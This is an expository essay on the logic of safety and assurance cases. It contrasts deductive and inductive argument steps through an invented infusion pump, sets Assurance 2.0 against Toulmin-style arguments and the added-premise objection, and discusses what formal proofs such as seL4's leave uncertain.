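# Inductive and deductive arguments in safety assurance, and the analysis of residual risk

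## Safety cases and the two kinds of argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, oil platforms, cars and medical devices. An assurance case has the same form but can concern any critical property, such as security or availability.

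The argument in a safety case moves in steps from what engineers know about a system to a conclusion about it. A deductive step guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true. An inductive step only makes its conclusion probable, so the conclusion could be false even if all the premises are true. Most safety cases contain a good deal of inductive reasoning, and engineers disagree about whether they should.

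### Who writes a safety case, and who decides on it

Older methods of assurance relied on rules about how to build things. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) gives the example of steam boilers. Engineers studied boilers that had exploded and used what they learned to write codes of good practice, down to details such as drilling rivet holes instead of punching them. Boiler explosions in Britain fell from 561 in the decade to 1875 to 317 in the decade to 1895. Because such codes are based on past accidents, they can miss new ways in which a new kind of machine might fail. A safety case instead makes the developer responsible for choosing the analyses and evidence and for explaining why they are enough.

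The idea of a safety case spread after a series of disasters. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988.

Usually the organisation that builds or operates a system writes the safety case, and somebody else decides whether to accept it. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended since 2014 that manufacturers submit a safety case with their application to sell a new or modified infusion pump, a device that delivers fluids such as drugs into a patient at a controlled rate. FDA staff judge whether the pump is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market, and they use reports from pumps in service to check the arguments. In other industries, a customer, a certification body or the developer's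 own management may decide.

*Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), by the Assurance Case Working Group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), says that a safety case should inform decisions throughout a system's life, from accepting the first concept to retiring the equipment, so its owners have to keep it up to date after approval. A case that nobody uses this way can do harm by reassuring people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, concluded that its safety case was essentially paperwork and had "missed the key dangers".

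### Claims, steps and evidence

A claim is a true-or-false statement, for instance that a pump's alarm sounds when its battery runs low. The top claim is the conclusion of the whole case. Subclaims support it and may need support of their own. The evidence at the bottom of the case consists of test results, analyses, records of use and expert opinion. An argument step is the move from subclaims or evidence to the claim they support, and the reasoning in that move is the step's strategy.

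In *On the Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby (2015) distinguishes two kinds of argument step. Some go from evidence to a claim, that is, from observations of the world to a statement about it. Others go from claims to a further claim and involve no new observation. For example, a test report describes only the pumps tested that day, so concluding from it that "the alarm works" takes a step of the first kind. A step of the second kind might then combine that claim with others to conclude that the pump copes with power failure.

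The wording of the top claim matters because, unless its terms are defined, two readers could accept every step of the argument and still disagree about what the case had shown. In a worked example, Hawkins starts from the claim that an infusion pump is "adequately safe for routine use" and then has to specify which pump, what counts as routine, and what "adequately safe" means before the argument can begin.

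Authors often draw the argument as a diagram, and two notations are common. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York, claims appear as rectangles called goals, strategies as parallelograms, and references to evidence as circles called solutions. Other symbols hold context, assumptions and justifications. A goal may not support itself, directly or indirectly. The other notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the British consultancy Adelard. Visually, the two differ mainly in their shapes and in the direction of their arrows, which run from claim down to support in GSN and from support up to claim in CAE. According to Rushby, a larger difference is that CAE authors tend to explain at length why a step is justified, while GSN authors rely more on the structure of the diagram. An argument drawn in either notation can still be poor, and the SCSC Assurance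 Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) states that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth.

### Hazard and risk

Most safety cases argue about hazards, which are potential sources of harm. The FDA sorts infusion pump hazards into four groups: errors in delivering the drug, delivery of the wrong drug, biological or chemical contamination, and injuries such as burns, electric shock or air in the bloodstream. Each hazard can have many causes. Fluid may run freely into a patient because a valve has broken, or because someone has hung the pump much too high above the bed.

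Risk is the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. When both are expressed as numbers, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 infusions and keeps the patient in hospital two extra days on average, it adds an expected 0.0002 hospital days per infusion. A rare death and a frequent bruise can have the same product, so many assessors report likelihood and severity separately. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group adopts the definition of safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a system can be acceptably safe and still hurt someone occasionally.

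### Deductive and inductive steps

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows necessarily from its premises, and sound if it is valid and the premises are also true. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group illustrates the difference with the oldest example in logic: all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal. Suppose Socrates turns out to be a cat with the philosopher's name. The second premise is then false, so the argument is unsound, yet it remains valid, because anyone who accepted both premises would still have to accept the conclusion. (The conclusion also happens to remain true, cats being mortal, but the argument no longer gives any reason to believe it.)

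An argument is either valid or not, but inductive strength comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) says that the premises of a valid argument totally support its conclusion, while those of a good inductive argument support it to some degree, perhaps measurable on a numerical scale. One natural scale is the probability that the conclusion is true if the premises are, written P(C | premises). This probability is 1 for a valid argument. It is lower for an inductive argument, and the closer it is to 1, the stronger the argument. Strength in this sense measures only how well the premises support the conclusion, so a very strong argument with a false premise can still mislead.

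A practical way to tell deductive from inductive arguments is to see how new information affects them. This argument is deductive: a bag holds 500 millilitres of fluid, which leaves at no more than 100 millilitres an hour, so the bag will take at least five hours to empty. If a nurse finds it empty after twenty minutes, at least one premise must have been false. Perhaps a valve broke and the fluid ran out under gravity. This argument is inductive: the last thousand infusions with this model of pump ran without trouble, so the next one probably will too. If the nurse then learns that a porter dropped this particular pump an hour ago, the conclusion loses much of its support, even though the premise is still true.

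Logicians call the property behind this test monotonicity. If premises A and B entail C, then A, B and any further premise D also entail C. New information can therefore overturn a deductive argument that looked sound only by showing either that a premise is false or that the argument was never valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) notes one technical exception in relevance logic, a deductive system that does not allow adding premises that have no bearing on the conclusion. Even in that system, true premises never lead to a false conclusion.

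New information can weaken an inductive argument, but it can also strengthen it. If a technician inspects the dropped pump and finds no damage, the argument regains most of the support it lost. New information cannot strengthen a valid argument in this way, because its premises already fully support its conclusion.

It is not always obvious which kind of argument an author means. In the GSN standard, a diagram of a goal with two supporting goals means that the truth of the lower two is "sufficient to establish" the truth of the upper one, which sounds deductive. Yet Hawkins, a contributor to the standard, describes the arguments in safety cases as mostly inductive. Rushby says that the subclaims imply the claim in a deductive step and suggest it in an inductive one. Shanahan (2022), in *Deductive and Inductive Arguments*, considers the boundary between the two types much harder to draw than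 people commonly recognise, and discusses dropping the distinction and looking only at the standards an argument meets. This approach suits reviewers of safety cases quite well, because they can ask whether all the premises of a step could be true and its claim false without first settling which type of argument the author meant.

### An invented infusion pump

In this invented example, a manufacturer has designed an infusion pump for hospital wards. The top claim of its safety case is that the pump is acceptably safe in hospital use. The manufacturer's analysts have listed three hazards, and the safety case has one subclaim for each.

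1. Free flow is controlled. If nothing holds the line shut, gravity can empty the bag into the patient. A clamp closes the line whenever someone opens the pump door, and on the test bench it closed every time.
2. Air in the line is controlled. A detector senses bubbles and sounds an alarm, so that a nurse can close the line by hand. Engineers injected bubbles into test pumps, and the alarm sounded every time.
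3. Battery failure is controlled. An alarm sounds well before the battery runs out, so that a nurse can plug the pump in. Engineers ran batteries down, and this alarm also sounded every time.

A hazard is "controlled" here if, when it arises by itself, the safeguard keeps its risk below an agreed limit. The last step of the argument goes from the three subclaims to the top claim.

Even if all three subclaims are true, the pump may still be unsafe because a plastic in its tubing releases a toxic chemical into one of the drugs the hospital uses. Nobody listed this fourth hazard, and it can poison the patient even when the clamp and both alarms work and the flow rate is correct.

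The pump could also be unsafe even if the list of hazards is complete. Suppose the two alarms share one loudspeaker, and the software gives the battery alarm priority. The engineers tested one fault at a time, so each alarm sounded when it should. Later, on a ward, an air bubble enters the line while the battery is nearly flat. The nurse hears only the battery alarm, plugs the pump in and walks away, and the air reaches the patient.

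The news about the tubing contradicts none of the three subclaims but still defeats the conclusion, so by the test above, the last step is inductive. The masked alarm gives the same result, but only because of how the manufacturer defined "controlled". If the manufacturer had meant controlled in all circumstances, the masked alarm would have made the second subclaim false. The fault would then lie in the evidence for that subclaim, because tests of one fault at a time reveal little about faults that coincide. Changing the wording can therefore move a doubt from one part of a case to another without making the pump any safer. The news about the tubing, however, contradicts no subclaim under either definition.

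Published examples have the same structure as the crude invented case. In the pump case that Hawkins works through, the manufacturer's hazard log also holds three entries (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection), and the top claim rests on one subclaim for each. The sample strategy in the GSN standard is to argue that the developer has eliminated all hazards, on the explicit assumption that "all credible hazards have been identified". The FDA recognizes this gap and recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete. It tells manufacturers to look for failures that arise when parts of the system interact, and points them to complaints, recall databases and published literature on similar pumps.

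If the analysts in the invented example had searched twenty years of recalls and found no hazards beyond their three, the top claim would be more probable, but the step would still be inductive. The manufacturer could make the step deductive by adding a side-claim that the list is complete and that no two hazards combine to do harm, but that side-claim would be very hard to support. If the manufacturer instead records the doubt without resolving it, it becomes a residual doubt, and the harm that might follow from it is part of the pump's residual risk, the risk that remains after all the protective measures.

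### Other uses of the words

Rushby calls "inductive" an unfortunately overloaded term, and in safety engineering "deductive" is not much better off.

Mathematical induction, despite its name, is deductive. A mathematician proves a statement for 1, then proves that whenever it holds for a whole number n, it also holds for n + 1, and concludes that it holds for every whole number from 1 upwards. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is n². This is true for n = 1, and adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, turns n² into (n + 1)². No later discovery about odd numbers could overturn the result. Programmers reason the same way about loops in software. If a pump's program starts with the total dose under its limit, and no single pass through the loop can take the total over the limit, the total stays under it however long the program runs.

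Hazard analysts use "inductive" and "deductive" to describe the direction of a search. Xing and Amari, in a handbook chapter on fault trees, call a method inductive if the analyst supposes a particular fault and works forward to its effects, and deductive if the analyst supposes that the system has failed and works back to the causes. Failure mode and effects analysis is inductive. An analyst might suppose that the invented pump's loudspeaker breaks and trace the effects. Fault tree analysis works back from a failure, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* describes it as deductive. The analyst would start from "air reaches the patient" and work back to the causes, which are that a bubble has entered the line and either the detector missed it or nobody responded to the alarm. An analyst who then asks why nobody responded may discover the masked alarm. Otherwise, the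 tree will be missing a branch, and the drawing won't reveal the omission. A safety claim based on a "deductive" fault tree can therefore depend on an inductive step.

Many philosophers use "induction" only for probable reasoning that generalises from observed cases to unobserved ones, such as concluding that the sun will rise in the east tomorrow because it has done so every day so far. In the eighteenth century David Hume objected that this reasoning assumes nature will continue as before, which nobody can prove by logic alone or support from past experience without arguing in a circle. Scientists and engineers still generalise, mostly with good results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats inference to the best explanation as a separate type, and arguments from analogy as another. A manufacturer uses analogy when it argues that a new pump will be safe because it closely resembles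 an old one. Writing on safety cases usually uses "inductive" in a wider sense that covers all of these types, because in each the premises could be true and the conclusion false.

In the invented case, the manufacturer uses induction in the narrow sense when it generalises from the clamps it tested to all the clamps it will sell, and more tests would make that step stronger. The step from three controlled hazards to a safe pump is not a generalisation from instances, and no number of clamp tests would reveal what is wrong with the tubing.

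## Can a probable argument be made deductive?

The last step of the invented pump case is inductive, because toxic tubing or a masked alarm could harm a patient even if all three subclaims are true. The manufacturer can make the step deductive by adding a side-claim that rules out both. Safety engineers disagree about whether this improves the argument, and philosophers have had much the same disagreement about arguments in general.

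### Adding a side-claim to the pump case

The manufacturer first has to define "acceptably safe". Suppose it means that every hazard, arising alone or together with others, carries a risk below the agreed limit. The manufacturer then adds this side-claim:

> Free flow, air in the line and battery failure are the pump's only hazards, and when two or three of them arise together, the risk is still below the limit.

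The step is now valid. If a hazard arises by itself, the side-claim implies that it is one of the three on the list, and the subclaim for that hazard implies that its risk is below the limit. If several hazards arise together, the side-claim implies that their joint risk is below the limit. These are the only possibilities, so anyone who accepts all four premises has to accept the top claim.

Write H1, H2 and H3 for the subclaims, S for the side-claim and T for the top claim. The manufacturer began with

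H1 and H2 and H3 *suggest* T

and now has

S and H1 and H2 and H3 *imply* T.

The pump is as dangerous as before. Toxic tubing and a masked alarm were each compatible with the original premises, but either would make the new premise, S, false. The manufacturer has exchanged an inductive argument with true premises for a valid argument that may be unsound, and anyone who doubted the original inference should doubt S at least as much.

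S is slightly harder to defend than the step it repairs. Suppose the pump's casing has a rough edge that scratches a nurse once in ten years. This fourth hazard makes S false, but the risk from it is far below the limit and the pump is still acceptably safe. The manufacturer could weaken S to say that any other hazard carries a risk below the limit, and the step would still be valid.

### The case for deductive steps

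In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want every step from claims to a further claim to be deductive, meaning that the side-claim and subclaims together entail the claim above them. They call this rule natural language deductivism, and it is part of Assurance 2.0, their method for writing and assessing safety cases. An argument that follows the rule has the structure of a proof but is written in ordinary language. Its premises are "reasonable or plausible", not certain as in a mathematical proof, so its conclusion is only reasonable or plausible too.

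With some help from Rushby's earlier paper on interpreting assurance arguments, their reasoning goes like this:

1. An unnoticed flaw in a safety case can get people hurt, so the authors should keep working until they are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision (a standard that Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility).
2. If the subclaims in a step could all be true and the claim false, some circumstance would make the difference, and the argument has not dealt with it.
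3. If a further premise would rule that circumstance out, the step is missing a subclaim, and the authors should add it. If nobody can imagine a premise that would repair the step, the step is a fallacy.
4. A step that only "strongly suggests" its claim is therefore either incomplete or fallacious, and the gap may hide a danger.
5. So the steps of a finished case should be deductive.

The rule does not cover steps from evidence to a claim. No number of bench tests entails that a clamp will close next time, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not claim otherwise. They ask instead whether the evidence is weighty enough, which depends largely on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Rushby accepts that this leaves the argument as a whole inductive. He aims to keep all the uncertainty in the assessment of evidence and out of the reasoning built on it.

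Rushby's best argument for making a probable argument deductive is practical. Most safety cases are too large for anyone to take in at once, so reviewers have to check them one step at a time. A reviewer can check a deductive step by deciding whether its premises imply its claim, without reading anything else. With an inductive step, the author has admitted that there is a gap between the premises and the claim. If the gap is negligible, the author might as well have called the step deductive. If something elsewhere in the case makes up for the gap, the reviewer has to find it and can no longer check the step by itself.

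He also argues that nobody can estimate the size of the gap in an inductive step. His reason is that if the authors had known anything about the missing premise, they would have been irresponsible not to add it, so they must know nothing about it. This does not seem to follow. A manufacturer that has sold twenty models of pump, and later found an unlisted hazard in four of them, can roughly estimate how often its hazard lists are incomplete, even though it does not know what is missing from the latest one. A manufacturer with no such record can estimate neither the gap nor the probability of the side-claim.

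Rushby concedes that strictly deductive steps may be very difficult to construct, but replies that assurance is difficult and that any simplicity gained from inductive steps is an illusion. People writing an argument can choose its intermediate subclaims freely, as mathematicians choose lemmas, and a good choice can make a hard argument manageable. Rushby speculates that the approach will suit claims about software correctness better than claims about the safety of a whole system. The pump case gives this guess some support, because the ways a pump might hurt someone are not limited in the way that a specification limits what "correct" can mean.

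### Five argument blocks

Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of step, called blocks. Each kind requires its own kind of side-claim, which gives authors some guidance about what to justify. The table applies the blocks to the invented pump.

| Block | What it does | In the pump case | A side-claim it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Replaces a vague claim with a precise one | "Acceptably safe" becomes "every hazard, alone or combined, carries a risk below the limit" | The limit is strict enough for hospital use |
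| Decomposition | Splits a claim over components, hazards, periods of time and so on | One subclaim for each hazard | There are no other hazards, and no combination is too risky |
| Substitution | Supports a claim about one thing with a claim about another | Clamps in the pumps on sale close because clamps of the approved design close | The factory follows the approved design |
| Calculation | Works out one figure from others | The battery lasts at least 30 minutes after the alarm, because 600 milliwatt-hours remain and the pump draws at most 1,200 milliwatts | The battery can deliver all the energy it has left |
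| Evidence incorporation | Goes from evidence to a claim about what it shows | A test report supports "the clamp closed in every test" | The report is about this model of clamp |

Evidence usually enters a case in two steps. The first, evidence incorporation, leads to a claim about "something measured", such as that the clamp closed in every test. The second, substitution, leads to a claim about "something useful", such as that the clamp closes whenever someone opens the door. The substitution needs a side-claim that the tests were representative of use on a ward, so an ordinary generalisation from samples becomes a premise.

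Few of these side-claims will have any support when a project starts. In *Assurance 2.0*, a manifesto for the method, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want engineers to begin the safety case at the earliest stages of design, before most of the evidence exists, so they tolerate inductive steps while a case is in development. They suggest that software tools give each such step a placeholder side-claim, in effect "something missing here". The placeholder makes the step deductive on paper, but no evidence supports it, so it stays in the diagram as a reminder of unfinished work.

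Their own example concerns a software test. Three subclaims support the claim that the testing process is sound: the testers have a sound way of telling right results from wrong ones, they follow a sound procedure, and the software they test is the software that will be used. The step from these subclaims to the claim becomes deductive if a side-claim is added that nothing else could make the testing unsound. Somebody has to justify the side-claim with an analysis much like a hazard analysis, and until then a draft could use the placeholder.

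The manifesto also allows inductive steps in a finished case, provided that the reasoning is "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary" and the case's authors acknowledge any remaining gap and give it special attention. The 2024 paper is stricter and argues that anything less than deduction must contain gaps or errors.

### Toulmin's model

Many safety engineers start from a different idea of what an argument is. In the 1950s the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a model that leaves room for exceptions, and Hawkins considers it the foundation of all the notations for safety arguments. It has six parts, which in the pump case might be as follows:

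- The *claim* is the conclusion. The pump is acceptably safe.
- The *data* are the facts offered in support. The safeguards control all three hazards.
- The *warrant* links the data to the claim. A pump is generally safe once its maker has controlled the hazards found by a thorough analysis.
- The *backing* is the evidence for the warrant. Hospitals have used many pumps developed in this way, and few have harmed anyone.
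- The *qualifier* gives the strength of the conclusion. The pump is "very probably" safe.
- The *rebuttal* lists exceptions. The conclusion fails if the analysts missed a serious hazard, or if hazards combine to do harm.

The rebuttal and the side-claim deal with the same possible exceptions. An author who follows Toulmin writes "unless the analysts missed a hazard", and an author who follows Bloomfield and Rushby writes "the analysts missed no hazard". The first author can conclude "very probably safe" without ruling out the exceptions. To reach any conclusion, the second must assert that there are no exceptions, and then has to defend that assertion.

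Hawkins accepts that safety arguments are mostly inductive, and tries to improve them by having authors look for challenges to each new layer of the argument before going on. In the insulin pump example, one challenge is that the hazard log may be incomplete. Experience with earlier pumps then reveals a fourth hazard, an allergic reaction to the pump's materials, so the authors add it to the log and give it a subclaim. Because there could still be a fifth, Hawkins adds a separate "confidence argument" about how well the analysts did their work, and a procedure for users to report new hazards. The example is constructed, so it cannot show how often such a search would succeed, but it does show that authors can ask the right question without making the step deductive.

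Rushby criticizes this tradition because papers on safety cases often cite Toulmin without explaining how to use his model. He thinks the model is better suited to disputes over religion or ethics, where people disagree about basic principles. He also sees no way to tell when an author has supplied enough confidence arguments, and fears that authors will add too many just in case.

The second complaint also applies to side-claims. Hawkins wants "sufficient confidence" that the hazard log is complete, and bases it on the rigour of the process, the qualifications of the people and the thoroughness of the review. Bloomfield and Rushby want the claim to be that all hazards have been identified, and suggest supporting it with evidence that analysts diligently applied a well-accepted method. A reviewer of either case would read much the same documents and wonder whether they were enough.

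### Five kinds of reasoning side by side

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that no single kind of reasoning is enough for an AI safety case. The researchers, most of them at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies. They say deduction will rarely be sufficient because it needs stable premises, and developers discover much of what an AI system can do only after training it. They want safety cases to combine five kinds of reasoning and to state which kind supports each claim.

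Types of reasoning other than deduction include induction in the narrow sense, such as generalising from test results. Abductive reasoning is inference to the best explanation. For example, engineers with three theories about why a system keeps crashing trace the crashes to a memory leak, repair it and see the crashes stop. Statistical reasoning quantifies uncertainty, as when an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the limit of 0.25. In analogical reasoning, a new diagnostic tool might seem safe because it shares its core design with one hospitals have used safely for two years.

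A deductivist could make all of these arguments deductive by adding a side-claim to each as a premise. The crash argument would need the side-claim that nothing else causes crashes, the risk score argument that the estimate is at most 0.07 too low, and the diagnostic tool argument that no difference between the two tools affects safety. None of these would be easy to establish, and Lee and colleagues could fairly ask what the engineers had gained by writing them down.

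The paper's own example of deductive reasoning is inductive, but an extra premise would make it deductive. The example concludes that an AI system for evaluating documents is acceptable and safe because it has four layers of protection: its developers have classified its risks and approved it, it has passed tests of fairness and robustness with more than 95% success, only authorised users can change it, and monitoring detects problems within 24 hours. All four layers could meet their criteria while the system did some kind of harm that none of them covers. The argument would be deductive if it included the premise that any system with these four layers is acceptably safe, but most reviewers would question that premise. Lee and colleagues recommend declaring the kind of reasoning, but doing so here did not reveal that the premise was missing.

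### The added-premise objection

The main objection to deductivism is that validity is too easy to achieve. Govier (1987), in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, points out that anyone can make any argument valid by adding "if these premises are true, then so is this conclusion", which philosophers call the associated conditional. In the pump case it would be "if the safeguards control free flow, air in the line and battery failure, then the pump is acceptably safe", and someone who knows nothing about pumps could add it.

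The method also works on nonsensical arguments. One of Govier's examples is "Roses are red, violets are blue; therefore Ed loves Sue". Adding the premise "if roses are red and violets are blue, then Ed loves Sue" makes the argument deductively valid.

If all good arguments must be valid, and any argument can easily be made valid, then validity does not distinguish good arguments from bad ones. All the differences in merit would lie in the premises, so logic would help people rewrite arguments but not judge them. The associated conditional does not help them judge the premises either, because they can only decide whether to believe it by asking whether the original step from premises to conclusion was a good one.

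Other additions also have problems. The manufacturer might generalise the conditional to "every pump whose safeguards control all its listed hazards is acceptably safe". A single pump from another company that met this condition but was not acceptably safe would refute the generalisation, even though the manufacturer only wanted to argue about its own. The manufacturer might instead add more specific premises, but there may always be another one to add. Govier adds five premises to a short argument about what counted as common sense in Voltaire's day and is still not sure that the result is valid.

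Refuting a premise that was added to make an argument deductive may also reveal little about the original argument. Suppose the manufacturer had claimed only that the pump was probably safe. A critic who adds "there are no other hazards" and then discovers the rough edge on the casing has refuted only the added premise, which the manufacturer never claimed.

Govier also draws on a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. Achilles gets a tortoise to accept A, B, and "if A and B, then Z". The tortoise will not conclude Z until Achilles writes down a further premise, that if all of these are true, then Z is true. Achilles adds it, and the tortoise asks for another premise linking the longer list to Z, and so on forever. Govier concludes that people must at some point follow a rule of inference without first adding it to the premises.

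Some of this matters less for safety cases than for everyday argument. Govier is largely concerned with interpreting other people's arguments, where a tidy reconstruction can misrepresent what somebody meant. Safety case writers are making their own argument and can change it. *Deductivism as an interpretative strategy*, a critical reply to another philosopher's defence of deductivism, allows deductive reconstruction where the arguer is, or ought to be, aiming at a deductive standard. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that safety case writers ought to aim at one. Assurance 2.0 also avoids the tortoise's regress, because each step comes with a written explanation of why the claim follows, which a reviewer accepts or rejects without needing a further premise.

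The point that validity is easy to achieve is harder to answer, and Bloomfield and Rushby in effect accept it. They treat an argument as valid if its diagram is connected, has a single top claim, and ends in evidence or acknowledged assumptions. Software can check these conditions without understanding the system. People have to judge whether a side-claim and subclaims really entail the claim above them, which Bloomfield and Rushby treat as a question of soundness.

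The objection also weakens their argument that a merely suggestive step is either fallacious or missing a subclaim. The associated conditional is always available, so every step is missing a subclaim in the strict sense, including the one about Ed and Sue. To separate incomplete steps from hopeless ones, a reviewer has to judge how plausible the missing premise is. People who accept inductive steps routinely make this kind of judgement about strength.

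### How much a stated premise helps

Groarke (2002), in *Johnson on the Metaphysics of Argument*, defends natural language deductivism against Govier and other critics. People who conclude C from P are committed to "if P, then C" whether they say so or not, so in Groarke's view it is fair to write it down and ask why anyone should believe it. The associated conditional is a last resort, for arguments like the one about Ed and Sue where nothing better is available. Usually there is something better. If a prosecutor argues that X is guilty because witnesses say they saw X commit the crime, the missing premise is that the witnesses are telling the truth. A jury can look into that. The argument is strong if the witnesses are many and reliable, and weak if they are few and dubious, so a deductive form still allows for degrees of strength. (Even here a doubt can hide in the wording, since an honest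 witness may have seen somebody who only looked like X.)

A side-claim is useful if people can investigate it without first deciding whether the step is good. The pump's side-claim meets this condition, but one half does so much more easily than the other.

The engineers can check the half about combinations. Three hazards can combine in only four ways, as three pairs or all together, so the engineers can test every one. When they test an air bubble with a nearly flat battery, they will find that one alarm masks the other. The number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the list, and ten hazards can combine in 1,013 ways, but the engineers still know the full set from which to choose their tests.

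The half about other hazards comes with no such list. A chemist could find the toxin in the tubing, but only if somebody thought to ask one, and the premise "there are no other hazards" does not mention tubing. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* discusses this sort of premise using a typical safety argument: the analysts looked for hazards adequately, the developers have dealt with every hazard the analysts found, therefore the developers have dealt with every hazard. Changing the first premise to "all hazards have been identified" makes the argument deductive, but Graydon writes that this would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction". The developers' only reason to believe the new premise is still that the analysts looked adequately.

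Graydon is right about where the uncertainty goes, but "merely" understates the change. A reviewer who reads that the search for hazards was adequate will probably check the analysts' qualifications and procedures, while one who reads that *all* hazards have been identified is more likely to try to think of a missing hazard. This is what Bloomfield and Rushby mean when they write that doubts have "nowhere to hide" in a deductive step.

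The effect is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The manifesto mentions "some success" in training engineers and managers, but doesn't compare its method with others. Graydon surveyed twenty papers that proposed making assurance arguments more formal, and found no substantial evidence in any of them that doing so helps. Many of those papers were about symbolic notation or automatic checking, which natural language deductivism does not require, so the survey is only indirect evidence against Bloomfield and Rushby.

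Graydon also cites a review of three real safety arguments, which found 45 fallacies. Sixteen were wrong reasons given for a claim, and ten were misleading uses of language, mostly ambiguity. Graydon observes that none of the fallacies was strictly an error of logical form, so an automatic proof checker might have missed them all. For example, a checker that accepts the premise that banks are next to rivers will prove that the Desert Bank, a financial institution, is next to a river. Side-claims would probably have helped with only some of the 45. Four were hasty generalisations, and two were fallacies of composition, in which the author assumes that a whole has some property because each of its parts does. A decomposition block requires authors to justify that assumption, but it would do much less to prevent ambiguity.

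People can also write a premise down and then ignore it. The sample argument in the GSN standard already assumes a complete list of hazards, and an author could copy that assumption into every safety case without learning anything about the product. A reviewer who sees such a premise should ask how the authors searched for other hazards and what findings would have led them to remove the premise.

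## What a formal proof leaves uncertain

Deductive argument is most likely to succeed with software, because programs are written in languages with exact rules. People can therefore prove theorems about a program, and another program, called a proof checker, can check every step. Engineers call this formal verification. The maker of the hypothetical infusion pump could use it to show that the software never lets the total dose exceed its limit, whatever sequence of buttons a nurse presses. Testing could cover only a few of those sequences.

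The theorem would be about the text of a program, though, and the safety case is about a pump on a ward.

### From the theorem to the pump

A formal proof relates two mathematical objects. One is the program, interpreted using a formal definition of its programming language. The other is the specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. The proof shows that the specification allows everything the program can do.

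To conclude that the pump will not overdose anyone, the manufacturer has to add side-claims. The specification must capture what the hospital needs, because a correct proof about an adult's dose limit does not protect a child. The hardware and everything connected to it must behave as the proof's model assumes; for example, the motor must deliver the volume that the software counts. The tools must also work, including the proof checker and the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions.

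McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, imagines a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification might require the program to clear an aeroplane to land only after its sensors report that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets that specification is purely a mathematical question. Another specification might require that the aeroplanes land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio, the pilots' obedience and the absence of aircraft not using the system. McCarthy calls a specification of a program's outputs illocutionary and a specification of the effects of those outputs perlocutionary. The terms come from the philosophy of language, where they distinguish commanding someone to do something from getting them to do it.

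A mathematician could also prove the perlocutionary specification, given a theory of how pilots and aeroplanes behave, but the proof would depend on that theory. Proving only the illocutionary specification doesn't remove this dependence from a safety case, because the case's top claim is about harm.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. Its developers proved that its C code meets its specification, and for some processors they extended the proof to the binary code that the machine runs. They also published a list of what they had to assume, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

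| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors, and a similar amount for others, are correct |
| Hardware | It works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Hardware management | The kernel handles memory caches and address translation correctly, and they do not affect its behaviour |
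| Boot code | About 1,200 lines have loaded the kernel and put it into a correct starting state |
| Virtual memory | The developers have identified every condition needed for memory to behave normally while the kernel runs |
| Direct memory access | Devices that can write to memory by themselves are absent or behave properly |
| Side channels | The hardware model includes every route by which secrets could leak (this matters only for the proof of confidentiality) |

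The developers also assume that the logic they used is consistent and that their proof checker handled this proof correctly. They consider the assumptions in the table much more likely to cause problems, which seems right.

Some of these premises are better supported than others. The developers reviewed the low-level code by hand, which gives some reason to believe that it is correct. They state that the assumption about side channels is false, because the model leaves out timing, so a program may be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The confidentiality theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model. A safety or security case that quoted the theorem without this restriction would be unsound.

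The assumption about virtual memory resembles the pump manufacturer's claim to have listed every hazard. The developers proved that the kernel meets certain conditions, but the proof checker could not verify that they had thought of all the necessary ones. "You have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions", they write. So even this proof contains a claim of completeness that rests on the developers' care and skill.

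A formal proof lets a reviewer examine a few specific premises instead of reading many thousands of lines of code for any possible mistake. The table omits the premise that the specification is what users want, and the seL4 project warns elsewhere that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not capture. The developers therefore continue to test the kernel. Gerwin Klein, who works on it, told Paulson (2025, *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*) that they test, among other things, the code that the proof assumes is correct, unverified configurations, timing, and whether the verified functions do what the designers intended.

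### Fetzer's argument

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that no proof could guarantee what a computer will do. He reasoned that an algorithm is a logical structure, so deduction can establish its properties, but a program loaded into a computer is part of a physical system, and people can learn how physical systems behave only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing the performance of programs was "not even a theoretical possibility".

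The article started a fierce dispute, which Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), tried to sort out. Barwise took over a summary of the argument by three of Fetzer's critics, Bevier, Smith and Young:

1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee the performance of programs by mathematics.
2. This is possible for algorithms, which no machine can execute, but not for programs that a machine can execute.
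3. So the attempt to guarantee reliability has little to offer and may do a lot of harm.

Fetzer called the summary reasonable, provided that the stated purpose was understood as his opponents' view.

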